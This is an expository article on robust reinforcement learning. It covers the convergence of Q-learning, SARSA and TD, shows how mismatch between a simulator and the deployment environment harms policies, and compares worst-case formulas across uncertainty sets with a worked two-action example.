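# Robust Q-learning, SARSA and TD Learning When the Training Environment Is Only Approximately Right

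## Learning from a simulator that differs from the deployment environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program takes an action, observes the new situation and a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward over time. Much of this learning happens in simulators because real robots are slow and break. But a simulator is only approximately right, so a way of acting that is ideal inside it can work poorly outside. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of training methods that allow for this gap. Q-learning, SARSA and TD learning, three of the oldest learning algorithms, have robust versions, and all of them build on the ordinary theory of Markov decision processes.

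### Markov decision processes and the standard updates

A Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a transition kernel $P$. The kernel gives the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The *nominal kernel*, $P^0$, is the kernel of the environment that generates the training samples.

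A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions. Its value function is the expected discounted reward from a given starting state $s$,

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\cdots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Its Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. Discounting keeps the sum finite: if no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

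Every value splits into the reward now and the discounted value of whatever state comes next. The Bellman equation expresses this split. For a fixed policy it reads

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^0(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

and for the best achievable Q-function, $Q^*$, it reads

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^0(s'|s,a)\max_b Q^*(s',b).$$

Anyone who has $Q^*$ has an optimal policy too: in each state, take the action with the largest entry.

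Let $T$ be the operation that turns any table $Q$ into the right-hand side of the last equation. $T$ is a contraction, meaning that if two tables differ by at most $d$ in any entry, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after $T$ is applied to both. So $Q^*$ is the only table that $T$ leaves unchanged, and applying $T$ repeatedly converges to $Q^*$ from any starting table. This procedure is value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, and it requires explicit values of $P^0(s'|s,a)$.

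Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. The learner keeps a table $Q_t$, and after observing a transition from $s_t$ under $a_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with reward $r_t$ it changes a single entry:

$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)=\eta_t\big[r_t+\gamma\max_b Q_t(s_{t+1},b)\big]+(1-\eta_t)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t).$$

The bracket is the *target*, and the step size $\eta_t$ sets how far the entry moves towards it. SARSA differs in one place. Its target is $r_t+\gamma Q_t(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the learner actually takes next and not the one that looks best. TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, evaluates a fixed policy and never tries to improve it:

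$$V_{t+1}(s_t) = (1-\eta_t)\,V_t(s_t)+\eta_t\big[r_t+\gamma V_t(s_{t+1})\big].$$

### Why the updates converge

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, showed why a table built from noisy single observations settles on the right values. Take Q-learning. The next state is a random draw from $P^0(\cdot|s_t,a_t)$, so the average of the target over that draw is exactly $(TQ_t)(s_t,a_t)$. In the language of statistics, the target is an unbiased sample of the value iteration step. Now subtract $Q^*$ from both sides of the update and write $\Delta_t = Q_t-Q^*$ for the error. The entry under revision obeys

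$$\Delta_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\eta_t)\,\Delta_t(s_t,a_t)+\eta_t F_t,\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[F_t\,|\,\text{past}]\big|\le\gamma\,\|\Delta_t\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\Delta_t\|_\infty$ is the largest error anywhere in the table. On average, then, each update pulls an entry towards an error that is smaller than the current worst one by a factor $\gamma$. The contraction supplies this inequality. The noise in $F_t$ remains, and the step sizes remove it if they satisfy

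$$\sum_t\eta_t=\infty,\qquad\sum_t\eta_t^2<\infty,$$

where for each state-action pair the sums run over the visits to that pair. The infinite sum lets an entry travel any distance from a bad initial guess, and the finite one keeps the accumulated noise bounded. A step of $1/n$ at the $n$-th visit satisfies both conditions. A constant step violates the second, and the entry goes on jittering around its limit.

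Robbins and Monro introduced these conditions in 1951 for a root-finding problem. Many step-size schedules satisfy both, including $1/n^{0.7}$, which ended with the smallest error when *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compared four schedules numerically.

The sum over visits can be infinite only if the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often, as Regehr and Ayoub (2021) explain in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*. How hard this is depends on how the learner gets its data. With a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a next state for any state-action pair on request, the learner can request each pair in turn. With a *single trajectory*, one continuing run under a fixed behaviour policy, the learner cannot choose which states it sees, and successive samples depend on one another. The convergence theorem still holds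 for such dependent data, and *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) contains a version checked in the proof assistant Lean, with step sizes $1/(t+2)^\nu$ for $\nu$ between 2/3 and 1.

TD(0) needs no separate argument because, as Jaakkola and colleagues note, TD learning converges to the same predictions as Q-learning in a process with one available action per state. SARSA needs more care because its target depends on the learner's next action. If the learner keeps exploring by sometimes trying random actions, SARSA learns the value of a policy that includes those random actions. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with three states and $\gamma=0.9$ in which exploration changes which action has the higher value. Without exploration, the better action at one state is worth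 75.8 and the other 74.9. When half of all actions are exploratory, those values become 58.6 and 58.8, because a serious mistake later on has become likely. The paper also proves that SARSA reaches $Q^*$ if exploration fades out while the learner still tries every action infinitely often. Exploration fades slowly enough if its probability at the $n$-th visit to a state is $c/n$, for some $c$ below 1.

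### Model misspecification

All these theorems concern the kernel that produced the data. Regehr and Ayoub's proof makes this easy to see. They use the transitions observed so far and the step sizes to construct an artificial decision process whose exact optimal Q-values equal the current Q-learning table. As data accumulate, the artificial process's transition probabilities approach those of the process that generated the data. Q-learning in a simulator therefore finds the optimal policy for the simulator.

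*Model misspecification* is a difference between the nominal kernel and the transition probabilities of the *deployment environment*, where the learned policy has to work. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017) considers a simulator with dynamics reasonably close to the true ones, or a process whose parameters drift over time. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) adds the case of a learner that trains in a similar environment because samples are easier to collect there. Statistical error also causes misspecification when engineers estimate the kernel from records, and this problem originally motivated *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Longer training in the simulator doesn't correct any of these errors, because it brings the table closer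 to $Q^*$ for the wrong kernel.

Small errors in the kernel can do a lot of damage. Li, Lan and Zhao (2022) show this in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* with two nearly identical processes. Their example uses costs, restated here as rewards. In the starting state the agent can go right or left. Going right gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Going left gives no immediate reward and leads to a chain of states where the only action is to move on. The last of the $k-1$ moves along the chain gives a reward of $(1+\epsilon)\gamma^{-(k-1)}$, for some small $\epsilon$ such as 0.01. Discounting cancels the large factor, so going left is worth $1+\epsilon$ from the start, which makes it optimal by a margin of $\epsilon$.

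In the near-copy, each move along the chain succeeds with probability $p$, say 0.99, and otherwise drops the agent into a dead end without reward. No transition probability has changed by more than 0.01. Going right is still worth 1, but going left is now worth $(1+\epsilon)p^{k-1}$. With the numbers above, a single risky move lowers the value of going left to 0.9999, just below that of going right. With ten risky moves it is 0.91, with a hundred 0.37, and with three hundred 0.05. In the last case, tossing a coin at the start would be far better than following the policy that was optimal in training. Going right is optimal in the copy and only $\epsilon$ worse than optimal in the original process.

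Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to sparse rewards, where a single reward follows a long stretch without any, and they suspect that the same mechanism makes many trained agents brittle. The example depends on the size of the late reward. For a hundred moves and $\gamma=0.9$, the reward at the end of the chain has to be about 38,000 times the reward for going right, which few applications would offer. For $\gamma=0.99$, a factor of 2.8 is enough. The danger is therefore mostly for agents with discount factors close to 1.

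### The robust Markov decision process

Suppose the agent's designer knew that each move along the chain succeeds with probability between 0.99 and 1. The designer could reasonably judge each policy by its result at the worst probability in that range, and going right would then be the best policy. The robust Markov decision process generalizes this approach. It replaces the single kernel with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ of all kernels within a given distance, the *radius*, of the nominal kernel. Designers use several distance measures, including total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

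The idea of a set of kernels is old: Satia and Lave confined the transition matrix to a polytope as early as 1973. The modern theory took shape between 2001 and 2005, and its authors like to describe it as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent, by convention "nature", chooses kernels from $\mathcal{P}$ so as to make the agent's reward as small as possible. The *robust value* of a policy is what the agent gets against this opponent,

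$$V^\pi_{\mathcal P}(s)=\min_{P_0,P_1,\ldots\,\in\,\mathcal P}\mathbb E\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\cdots\big],$$

where the process starts in $s$ and $P_t$ governs the transition at time $t$. A robust optimal policy makes this value as large as possible. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, showed that finding such a policy is NP-hard for arbitrary sets, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time, but that the problem is tractable for convex ones.

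How the set fits together across states matters as well. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, showed that the theory works if the set has a property called *rectangularity*, which Epstein and Schneider had introduced shortly before in the economics literature on uncertain priors. A set is rectangular if nature may choose the next-state distribution separately for every state-action pair:

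$$\mathcal P=\bigotimes_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}.$$

With a rectangular uncertainty set, nature's choice at one state-action pair never limits its later choices. This assumption is not always realistic. For example, if the real uncertainty is the friction of a robot's wheels, friction is the same everywhere, but a rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery in one state and sticky in the next, which can make the resulting policies too cautious.

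In return, rectangularity gives a recursion. Fix the first action. The total reward is the immediate reward plus the discounted value from the next state on. Because nature's first choice leaves all its later choices open, nature can still force the worst continuation from whatever state comes next. Minimising over a whole sequence of kernels therefore reduces to minimising over one distribution, with the robust value of the next state already inside. The result is the robust Bellman equation,

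$$Q^*_{\mathcal P}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_b Q^*_{\mathcal P}(s',b).$$

The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in taking a minimum over the uncertainty set. Iyengar insisted that the equation describes the robust value if and only if this set is rectangular, and complained that an earlier report by Nilim and El Ghaoui had used the equation without stating this condition.

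The right-hand side defines the *robust Bellman operator* $T_{\mathcal P}$, and this too contracts by $\gamma$. The proof is short. Let $u$ and $v$ be two lists of next-state values, and let $p_v$ be the distribution in $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ that minimises $p\cdot v=\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')$. Then

$$\min_p p\cdot u-\min_p p\cdot v\;\le\;p_v\cdot u-p_v\cdot v\;=\;p_v\cdot(u-v)\;\le\;\|u-v\|_\infty.$$

Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives the same bound in the other direction. If $u$ and $v$ come from two tables $Q$ and $Q'$ by taking the best action in each state, they differ by no more than the tables do, so the factor $\gamma$ in front of the minimum gives the contraction. The last inequality holds because $p_v$ is a probability distribution, with no negative entries and a sum of 1. An algorithm that allows other vectors in the set can lose the contraction.

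Robust value iteration, the repeated application of $T_{\mathcal P}$, therefore converges to $Q^*_{\mathcal P}$ as fast as ordinary value iteration. At $\gamma=0.9$, 22 sweeps cut the error by a factor of ten. Each sweep takes more computation because it must solve a small minimisation problem for every state-action pair. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, solved these problems by bisection for sets based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, with extra computation that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

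They also proved that the order of play does not matter:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P_0,P_1,\ldots}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\min_{P_0,P_1,\ldots}\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The agent commits before nature on the left and after nature on the right. Moving second never hurts the agent, so the right side is at least as large as the left. For the other direction, let $P^*$ be the kernel formed from the minimising distributions for the solution $Q^*_{\mathcal P}$ at every state-action pair. With $P^*$ in place, the robust Bellman equation is the ordinary Bellman equation of $P^*$, so even an agent that knew $P^*$ in advance could not get more than the robust value. A robust optimal policy is thus an ordinary optimal policy for the worst kernel in the set.

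The definition of the robust value lets nature switch kernels at every step, which is a harsher assumption than a fixed simulator error, such as a wrong mass for a robot's arm, requires. Iyengar proved that this makes no difference for stationary policies, which react to a given state in the same way at all times, because nature can do as much harm to such a policy by keeping to one kernel. The two models differ only for agents that remember the past. If the kernel is fixed, such an agent could gradually work out which one it faces and adapt, and a stationary policy is then no longer the best choice. The robust learning algorithms look for stationary policies, so the harsher assumption does not change the worst-case value of any policy they consider.

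### Samples from the wrong kernel

These dynamic programming results all assume that the uncertainty set is known. The set is centred at $P^0$, so a learner that does not know $P^0$ cannot compute the minimum over $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. Roy and colleagues explain that a designer can often say how far off the simulator might be, but the learner only observes next states drawn from unknown probabilities.

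The learner could estimate $P^0$ by counting transitions and then run robust value iteration on the estimate. Wang and Zou object to the memory this takes. A table of transition probabilities has one entry for every combination of state, action and next state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it has ten million entries, while a Q-table has ten thousand. Another approach, adversarial training, uses a second program to disturb the simulator during training. This requires a simulator whose transitions the designer can alter at will. Wang and Zou noted in 2021 that such methods had succeeded in practice but lacked convergence guarantees.

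A robust counterpart of Q-learning would store only the Q-table and update it from one observed transition at a time. But the samples come from $P^0$, while the values to be learned are those under the worst kernel in the uncertainty set. Wang and Zou call this the "off-transition-kernel" setting, by analogy with off-policy learning, where the data come from a different policy than the one under study. Ordinary Q-learning works without knowing $P^0$ because an expected value is linear in the probabilities, so a single next state gives an unbiased target. The minimum over an uncertainty set is in general not linear in $P^0$, so a target computed the same way from a single next state is generally biased.

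For example, suppose there are two possible next states, with values 0 and 1 and nominal probability 1/2 each, and nature can shift up to 0.1 of probability from one to the other. The worst-case expected value is 0.4. A learner that samples one next state and centres the uncertainty set there, as if that state were certain, computes 0.9 after the good state. After the bad state it computes 0, because the good state has no probability left to shift. These targets average 0.45. With step sizes that satisfy both sum conditions, the learner averages out the noise in the targets and converges to 0.45 instead of 0.4.

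## Worst-case objectives and the uncertainty sets that define them

The robust Bellman equation contains one term that a designer still has to make concrete, the lowest expected next-state value that nature can force:

$$\min_{q\in\mathcal P_{s,a}} q\cdot V,\qquad V(s')=\max_b Q(s',b).$$

Here $q$ ranges over the distributions within the radius of the nominal distribution, $p^0=P^0(\cdot|s,a)$. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, note that the radius may differ between state-action pairs and that a radius of zero recovers the ordinary, non-robust problem. The distance measure determines which next states $q$ can give positive probability.

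In a process with four possible next states, worth 10, 5, 1 and 0, an agent chooses between two actions with the same immediate reward. Action A always leads to the state worth 5. Action B leads to the state worth 10 or the state worth 1, each with probability 1/2. Neither action leads to the state worth 0. A standard agent picks B because its expected next-state value is 5.5, compared with 5 for A. A robust agent with a radius of 0.2 may pick either action, depending on the distance measure.

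### The ℓ2 ball

Roy and colleagues, whose paper introduced robust Q-learning, use the Euclidean length of the difference. In their set $q=p^0+x$, where the entries of $x$ sum to zero and $\|x\|_2\le\kappa$. Because the entries sum to zero, subtracting a constant from all values leaves $x\cdot V$ unchanged. Let $\bar V$ be the plain average of $V$ over all states. Then $x\cdot V=x\cdot(V-\bar V)$, which is lowest when $x$ points directly away from $V-\bar V$. If $x$ has to satisfy no other condition, the worst case is

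$$\min_q q\cdot V=p^0\cdot V-\kappa\,\|V-\bar V\|_2.$$

In the example, the average is 4, the deviations from it are 6, 1, −3 and −4, and their Euclidean length is $\sqrt{62}\approx7.87$. The penalty for each action is a fifth of that length, or 1.57, so A's value falls to 3.43 and B's to 3.93.

Roy and colleagues treat the ball as a special case of the ellipsoid $x^\top A x\le1$ and set $A=I/r$ for a ball of radius $r$. That matrix gives a ball of radius $\sqrt r$, which is about 0.45 when $r=0.2$. The correct matrix for radius $r$ is $A=I/r^2$.

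The vectors that attain these minima are not probability distributions. For action A, the worst vector gives the state worth 10 a "probability" of −0.15, because the minimization lowers the probability of good outcomes and A already has zero probability of leading to that state. The true uncertainty set excludes such vectors, but enforcing the exclusion requires $p^0$, which the learner doesn't know. The 2017 algorithm therefore uses a *proxy set* that omits this constraint. The discussion of robust Q-learning covers how this weakens the convergence guarantees.

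With the exclusion in force, the worst case has a formula with one extra number $\mu(s')\ge0$ per state:

$$\min_q q\cdot V=\max_{\mu\ge0}\Big\{p^0\cdot(V-\mu)-\kappa\,\big\|(V-\mu)-\overline{(V-\mu)}\big\|_2\Big\}.$$

The numbers $\mu(s')$ are Lagrange multipliers for the conditions $q(s')\ge0$. They lower the values of states whose probability has already been reduced to zero, which removes those states from the penalty. For action A, the best $\mu$ lowers the 10 to 2, the average of the other three values. The remaining deviations are 3, −1 and −2, with length 3.74, and the worst case is 4.25. For action B, the proxy set would give negative probability to the state worth 5. Lowering that value to 3.67 hardly changes the length, which is now 7.79, and the worst case is 3.94. Requiring nonnegative probabilities therefore raises the worst case by 0.83 for A and 0.02 for B, which makes A the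 better choice.

The ℓ2 penalty also grows with the number of states $S$, because $\|V-\bar V\|_2$ equals $\sqrt S$ times the standard deviation of the values across states. A radius that is mild for a small problem is therefore far too big for a large one. With 10,000 states and $\kappa=0.2$, the proxy set subtracts 20 standard deviations from every expected value.

### R-contamination and total variation

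Wang and Zou, in their 2021 paper on online robust learning, borrowed a set from robust statistics. An *R-contaminated* distribution mixes the nominal one with anything at all:

$$q=(1-R)\,p^0+R\,q',\qquad q'\text{ any distribution over the states}.$$

Nature does best by putting all of $q'$ on the worst state, so

$$\min_q q\cdot V=(1-R)\,p^0\cdot V+R\min_{s'}V(s').$$

In a sequel, *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zou (2022) describe this as an adversary that can perturb a transition arbitrarily, but only with a small probability $R$. They recommend the set for systems that suffer random disturbances, attacks or outliers in the data. The adversary can even force a jump to a state that $P^0$ never reaches from the current one, because the minimum in the formula runs over every state of the process. In the example, a fifth of all transitions end in the state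 worth 0, which makes A worth 4.0 and B worth 4.4.

The *total variation* distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences of their probabilities,

$$d_{TV}(q,p^0)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-p^0(s')|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions lies between 0 and 1 and equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. With a radius of $\sigma$, the uncertainty set contains every distribution that can be reached by moving at most $\sigma$ of the probability. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) constructs the worst case by redirecting transitions. A value threshold separates the best share $\sigma$ of next states, by probability, from the rest. Transitions to states below the threshold are unchanged, while transitions to states above it go instead to the lowest-valued state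 of the whole process. A transition to a state exactly at the threshold is redirected to that same state with whatever probability brings the total redirected share to $\sigma$.

For action B, the threshold is 10, and nature redirects 40% of the arrivals there, which is 0.2 of all transitions. Each costs the agent 10, so B falls from 5.5 to 3.5. For action A, nature redirects 0.2 of the transitions from the state worth 5 and the agent is left with 4.0. In general, if $V_{top}$ is the average value of the best share $\sigma$ of outcomes, then

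$$\min_q q\cdot V=p^0\cdot V-\sigma\,\big(V_{top}-\min_{s'}V(s')\big).$$

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent dual form. Let $[V]_\alpha$ be the list of values with everything above $\alpha$ cut down to $\alpha$. Then

$$\min_q q\cdot V=\max_{\alpha}\Big\{p^0\cdot[V]_\alpha-\sigma\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\},$$

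where $\alpha$ ranges from the lowest value in the process to the highest. The dual replaces a search over all distributions, with one unknown per state, by a search over a single number. For A the best $\alpha$ is 5, for B it is 10. The cutting does the same job as $\mu$ in the ℓ2 formula. Without it, the penalty would be $\sigma$ times the full range of values, 2 for both actions, and A would drop to 3.0 because nature would again be taking probability from a state that A never reaches.

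Contamination and total variation differ in when nature gets to choose. The contamination adversary takes over a random share of the transitions, good and bad alike. The total variation adversary can wait for the outcome and spoil only the best ones. It can also do anything that the contamination adversary can, since

$$d_{TV}\big((1-R)p^0+Rq',\,p^0\big)=R\,d_{TV}(q',p^0)\le R.$$

The contamination set therefore lies inside the total variation ball of the same radius. A minimum over a larger set is never higher, so total variation is more pessimistic. Remark 1 of Wang and Zou's 2021 paper states the inclusion correctly but wrongly concludes that the total variation set is less conservative. The gap between the two worst cases is $\sigma$ times the difference between $V_{top}$ and the ordinary expected value. It is zero for action A, whose outcome never varies, and 0.9 for action B.

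Access to every state can make both adversaries harsher than a designer intends. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) tests several uncertainty sets on the textbook gambler's problem, in which a gambler bets on coin flips until the balance reaches 50 or 0. A designer would have in mind a coin with a different bias, but the total variation adversary can make the balance drop straight to 0 on a fifth of the flips, even if the gambler staked only one dollar.

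### Chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Two other measures weigh each change against the nominal probability:

$$\chi^2(q,p^0)=\sum_{s'}\frac{(q(s')-p^0(s'))^2}{p^0(s')},\qquad D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p^0)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{p^0(s')}.$$

Neither has an upper limit, and both are infinite if $p^0(s')=0$ and $q(s')>0$ for some $s'$. No finite radius therefore lets nature send the agent to a state that $P^0$ never reaches from the current state and action. Nature can only change the probabilities of outcomes that are possible under $P^0$.

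The order of the arguments in a divergence affects which distributions the uncertainty set contains. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) lists worst-case formulas for five sets, and these formulas are the same for average and discounted reward. The paper's printed definition of the chi-square set divides by $q(s')$ instead of $p^0(s')$, which taken literally would admit distributions that give positive probability to next states where $p^0(s') = 0$. The paper's formula for that set matches the usual definition, which divides by $p^0(s')$.

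Shi and colleagues state the chi-square dual as

$$\min_q q\cdot V=\max_\alpha\Big\{p^0\cdot[V]_\alpha-\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_{p^0}([V]_\alpha)}\Big\}.$$

If no value needs cutting, the worst case is the mean minus $\sqrt\sigma$ standard deviations, both taken under $p^0$. Action B has a standard deviation of 4.5, so its worst case is $5.5-0.447\times4.5=3.49$. The worst-case distribution lowers the probability of the state worth 10 from 0.5 to 0.28. Action A has zero variance, so its worst case is still 5.

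The cut-off $\alpha$ matters when the values of the possible next states are highly skewed. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a state worth 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 9.95, so without the cut-off, the mean minus $\sqrt{0.2}$ standard deviations would be −3.45, which is below the lowest possible value. In the worst case, the probability of reaching the state worth 100 falls to zero, so the maximum is at $\alpha=0$ and the worst-case value is 0.

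For Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence the dual is

$$\min_q q\cdot V=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\sigma-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}p^0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\Big\},$$

with the limit as $\lambda\to0$ standing in for $\lambda=0$. Xu and colleagues show that the search for $\lambda$ can stop at the highest possible value divided by $\sigma$. The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so better outcomes shrink by larger factors. The number $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the worst case falls as the radius grows.

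For action B, the best $\lambda$ is 6.34. The factor $e^{-9/6.34}\approx0.24$ lowers the odds of reaching the state worth 10 from even to about one to four, so its probability drops to 0.195 and B's worst-case value is 2.75. Raising the radius by 0.01 would lower that value by another 0.06. At a radius of $\log2\approx0.69$, the probability of the good outcome can fall to zero, and B is worth 1. Larger radii don't lower its value further, because no model in the uncertainty set can reach the state worth 0. Action A is worth 5 at every radius.

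A simple approximation shows what the KL set penalises. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, build an algorithm on the expansion

$$\min_q q\cdot V=p^0\cdot V-\sqrt{2\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_{p^0}(V)}+O(\sigma).$$

For action B it gives 2.65, close to the exact 2.75 even though the radius of 0.2 is not very small. To a first approximation, then, a KL-robust agent penalizes variance, and a KL ball of radius $\sigma$ acts like a chi-square ball of radius $2\sigma$.

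Because of this dependence on variance, chi-square and KL sets add no robustness when the simulator is deterministic. If every action has a single possible outcome, every variance is zero and the sets contain only the nominal kernel, so the robust policy is the standard one. In Li and colleagues' chain, for example, moves that never fail in training fail with probability 0.01 in the near-copy. Total variation and contamination sets of radius 0.01 contain the near-copy, but no chi-square or KL set does, whatever its radius. An agent trained to be robust over a chi-square or KL set would therefore still walk down the chain.

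### Wasserstein distance

None of these sets takes account of how far apart two states are. For a robot, a transition that ends a centimetre off target counts as just as new as one that ends in the next room. The Wasserstein distance does distinguish the two. The designer supplies a distance $d(s',y)$ between states, and the distance between two distributions is the cheapest way of transporting the probability of one to make the other:

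$$W_m(q,p^0)=\Big(\min_\omega\sum_{s',y}\omega(s',y)\,d(s',y)^m\Big)^{1/m},\qquad m\ge1.$$

Here $\omega(s',y)$ is the amount of probability that moves from $s'$ to $y$. Wang and colleagues derive the worst case for a ball of radius $\sigma$:

$$\min_q q\cdot V=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\sigma^m+\sum_{s'}p^0(s')\min_y\big[V(y)+\lambda\,d(s',y)^m\big]\Big\}.$$

For each nominal outcome $s'$, nature chooses a nearby low-value state $y$, subject to a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. $P^0$ may assign zero probability to $y$, but moving probability to distant states uses up the budget quickly.

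The answer in the example depends on the distance between states. If all pairs of different states are one unit apart and $m=1$, the Wasserstein distance is the total variation distance, and the worst cases are again 4.0 for A and 3.5 for B. Suppose instead that the states lie on a line in order of value, with neighbours one unit apart. The worst case for A then moves 0.2 of the probability one step, from the state worth 5 to the state worth 1, which leaves 4.2. The worst case for B moves 0.2 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 5, which leaves 4.5. Changing only the distance has therefore changed the decision from A to B, because moving probability from the good state to the ruinous one now uses more of the budget.

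### Which sets reverse the choice

The table lists the worst cases at radius 0.2, along with the radius above which A becomes the better action.

| Uncertainty set | A | B | Better action | A wins above radius | New states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 5 | 5.5 | B | – | – |
| ℓ2 ball, no probability constraints | 3.43 | 3.93 | B | never | yes |
| ℓ2 ball within the probability simplex | 4.25 | 3.94 | A | 0.12 | yes |
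| R-contamination | 4.0 | 4.4 | B | never | yes |
| Total variation | 4.0 | 3.5 | A | 0.10 | yes |
| Chi-square | 5 | 3.49 | A | 0.012 | no |
| KL | 5 | 2.75 | A | 0.006 | no |
| Wasserstein, states on a line | 4.2 | 4.5 | B | never | yes, nearby ones first |

The ℓ2 ball without probability constraints can't reverse the choice because its penalty, $\kappa\|V-\bar V\|_2$, doesn't depend on the action. If every state-action pair has the same $\kappa$, the robust equation subtracts the same number everywhere, so the ordinary optimal Q-function minus a constant solves it, and the greedy policy is the standard policy. A designer can get different behaviour from this set only by varying its size or shape between state-action pairs, which Roy and colleagues' definition permits.

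Contamination keeps the order for a related reason. It multiplies every expected value by $1-R$ and adds the same amount, $R\min V$, to each, so between actions with equal immediate rewards, the one with the higher nominal expectation still ranks higher. Contamination can still change a policy, because it reduces the weight of future rewards relative to immediate ones. In the robust Bellman equation, the term $\gamma R\min V$ is the same for all state-action pairs, so it shifts all rewards equally and leaves an ordinary decision process under $P^0$ with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. The same factor appears in the policy gradient that Wang and Zou derived in 2022. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.2$ it is 0.792, which shortens the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 100 steps to about 5. A contamination-robust agent is therefore more willing to give up a distant reward for a quick one, as it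 should be in Li and colleagues' chain, but it does not penalize an action simply for having uncertain outcomes.

The sets that do reverse the choice have penalties that depend on the action's own outcomes. Total variation penalizes B more because each redirected transition loses 10 under B but only 5 under A. Chi-square and KL penalize variance, which A doesn't have. The ℓ2 ball within the simplex penalizes A less because A gives the state worth 10 no probability that could be removed.

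The thresholds for chi-square and KL are low because these sets contain no kernel that lowers A's value, not because they are harsher in general. Total variation lowers A's worst-case value by a full point. It lets either action land in the state worth 0, so the comparison depends on how much each would lose. Under chi-square and KL, A can't land there, and the safe action wins at almost any radius.

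Equal radii also don't mean equal amounts of uncertainty. For action B, a radius of 0.2 lets the adversary shift 0.2 of the probability under total variation, 0.22 under chi-square and 0.31 under KL. Chi-square and total variation give almost equal values, 3.49 and 3.5, only because the total variation adversary moves slightly less probability to a slightly worse state. In general, the KL divergence never exceeds $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so the chi-square ball lies inside the KL ball of the same radius, and KL is always at least as pessimistic as chi-square. By Pinsker's inequality, $d_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, a KL ball of radius 0.2 lies inside a total variation ball of radius 0.32. No such inclusion holds between total variation and KL at equal radii, which is why KL can be milder than total variation for A and harsher for B.

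The gambler's problem shows the same mismatch. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 in training and nature can change only the coin. At a radius of 0.2, the heads probability can fall to 0.5 under total variation, 0.495 under chi-square and 0.39 under KL. The game favours the house when this probability is below 0.5, so only the chi-square and KL sets contain coins that favour the house. Xu and colleagues found that policies trained with this coin and radius behaved differently depending on the set, and they attribute this to whether the set contains such coins.

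The kind of error the designer expects is therefore a better guide to choosing an uncertainty set than the radius. If the simulator has the right outcomes with the wrong frequencies, as with a biased coin or uncertain customer demand, chi-square and KL describe the error well. If the simulator may have left out a failure altogether, they offer no protection, and the designer needs total variation, contamination or Wasserstein distance. Total variation guards against the loss of the best outcomes, and contamination guards against random disturbances. Wasserstein distance suits errors that are small in space, if the designer can define "small". Contamination makes learning easier because, as Wang and colleagues point out, its worst case is linear in $P^0$, while those of the other sets they list are not.

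## Robust Q-learning with a set centred on unknown probabilities

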